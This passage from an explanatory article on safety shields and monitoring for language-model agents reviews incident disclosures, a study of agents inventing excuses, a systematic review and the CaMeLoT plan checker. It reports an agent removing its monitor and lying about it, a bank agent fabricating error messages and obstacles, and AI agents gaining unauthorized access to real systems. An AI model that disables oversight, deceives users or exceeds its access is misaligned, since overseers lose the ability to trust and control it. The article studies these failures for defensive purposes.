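One of the agents then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. A labeler that relied on the agent's account would have recorded a false state, which supports Anthropic's decision to withhold such accounts from the guard model. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behavior. A hard rule might suit this case, since a program can check whether monitoring is still on, and routine work should rarely require turning it off.

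### Agents that invent excuses

Blocking can also affect what an agent tells its user. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a deployment test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. When a user threatened it, the agent produced fake error messages and resumed normal service once the user relented.

The researchers followed this up with simulated bank agents. A workflow program blocked the customer's main request, and a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. At the four lowest levels of pressure, the program rejected 89 steps in 360 turns, and the agent invented no excuses. It began to do so only at higher levels, where its instructions also ruled out honest replies such as admitting to being an AI. In eight sessions of 60 turns at two of these levels, it invented obstacles in six, on between 1 and 30 turns. The stricter level produced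 about five times as many such turns as the milder one. (The paper gives a ratio of 3.8, but it averages over all the sessions at one level and only those with inventions at the other.)

The evidence comes from one model, released in 2024. Each level also added to the instructions from earlier levels, which had permitted plausible explanations and hinted at such behavior, so the inventions weren't entirely spontaneous. Still, the 89 rejected steps suggest that blocking alone wasn't the cause.

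A classical shield always leaves at least one action available, and for a language agent one of the available actions should be an honest answer. Under the airline's rulebook, for example, the agent transfers a customer whose trip it can't cancel. A shield that checks only tool calls wouldn't detect an agent that invents a system failure as an excuse, because the lie involves no forbidden call.

### Why disclosed cases don't give an error rate

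Companies decide which incidents to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports in September 2026, sets out a voluntary procedure. Anthropic withheld many details of its October cases, including the names of the affected organizations, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a particular shield would have stopped the actions.

Even a company that searches its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a fourth case because Anthropic had overlooked some transcripts of runs with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

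Four incidents in 481 million transcripts isn't a useful error rate for a shield. Many of those transcripts may have given the agent no opportunity to do similar harm, and in the four incidents the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic ships with its released models. To measure a shield's miss rate, a company would need to know how many forbidden actions its agents proposed, including those nobody noticed.

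### A systematic review of 38 studies

The academic literature is weak in a different way, because most findings rest on very few studies. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. They followed PRISMA, a standard protocol for systematic reviews, and kept 38 of 71 records.

The systematic review describes specification as the bottleneck and run-time monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules, though monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Its main figure for monitoring, a 65.37 percent reduction in unsafe actions by a household agent, matches the result for ProbGuard's warnings. ProbGuard took its facts from a simulator, so this result doesn't show that monitoring works when a model has to read the state from text.

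The review also found no approach that combines sound verdicts, complete coverage, scalability, a correct link between formulas and the world, and preserved usefulness. It rates the certainty of its nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The verifier tax, for example, comes from a single study. The grade means that further studies are likely to give substantially different figures, not that the claims are false.

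Dantas and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in six studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12. They could not rate the other six, which contained no claim to assess. They also didn't record who funded the studies, which would have been useful because researchers in this field often test their own systems.

A single reviewer did the review's original screening. Three authors later screened a repeated search independently and agreed well (kappa = 0.81). Their agreement suggests that the criteria were clear, but it doesn't show whether the search found all the relevant work. None of the eight main search strings contains "shield" or "guardrail", so the review may underrepresent guard models.

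None of the 38 studies was published after May 2026. A less formal search through August found four more papers, which the review cites only as supporting evidence. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers came too late for the main search, as did *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs.

CaMeLoT builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which one model writes a plan as a short program and another, without access to tools, extracts values from untrusted text. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine and checks every path against temporal rules. One rule concerns payments:

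$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\textit{send\_money} \rightarrow \neg(\textit{recipient\_tainted} \vee \textit{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path", and a value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. The program can trace a value's origin through the plan without determining whether the source text is true. At the airline, a similar rule could forbid any cancellation based only on the customer's message.
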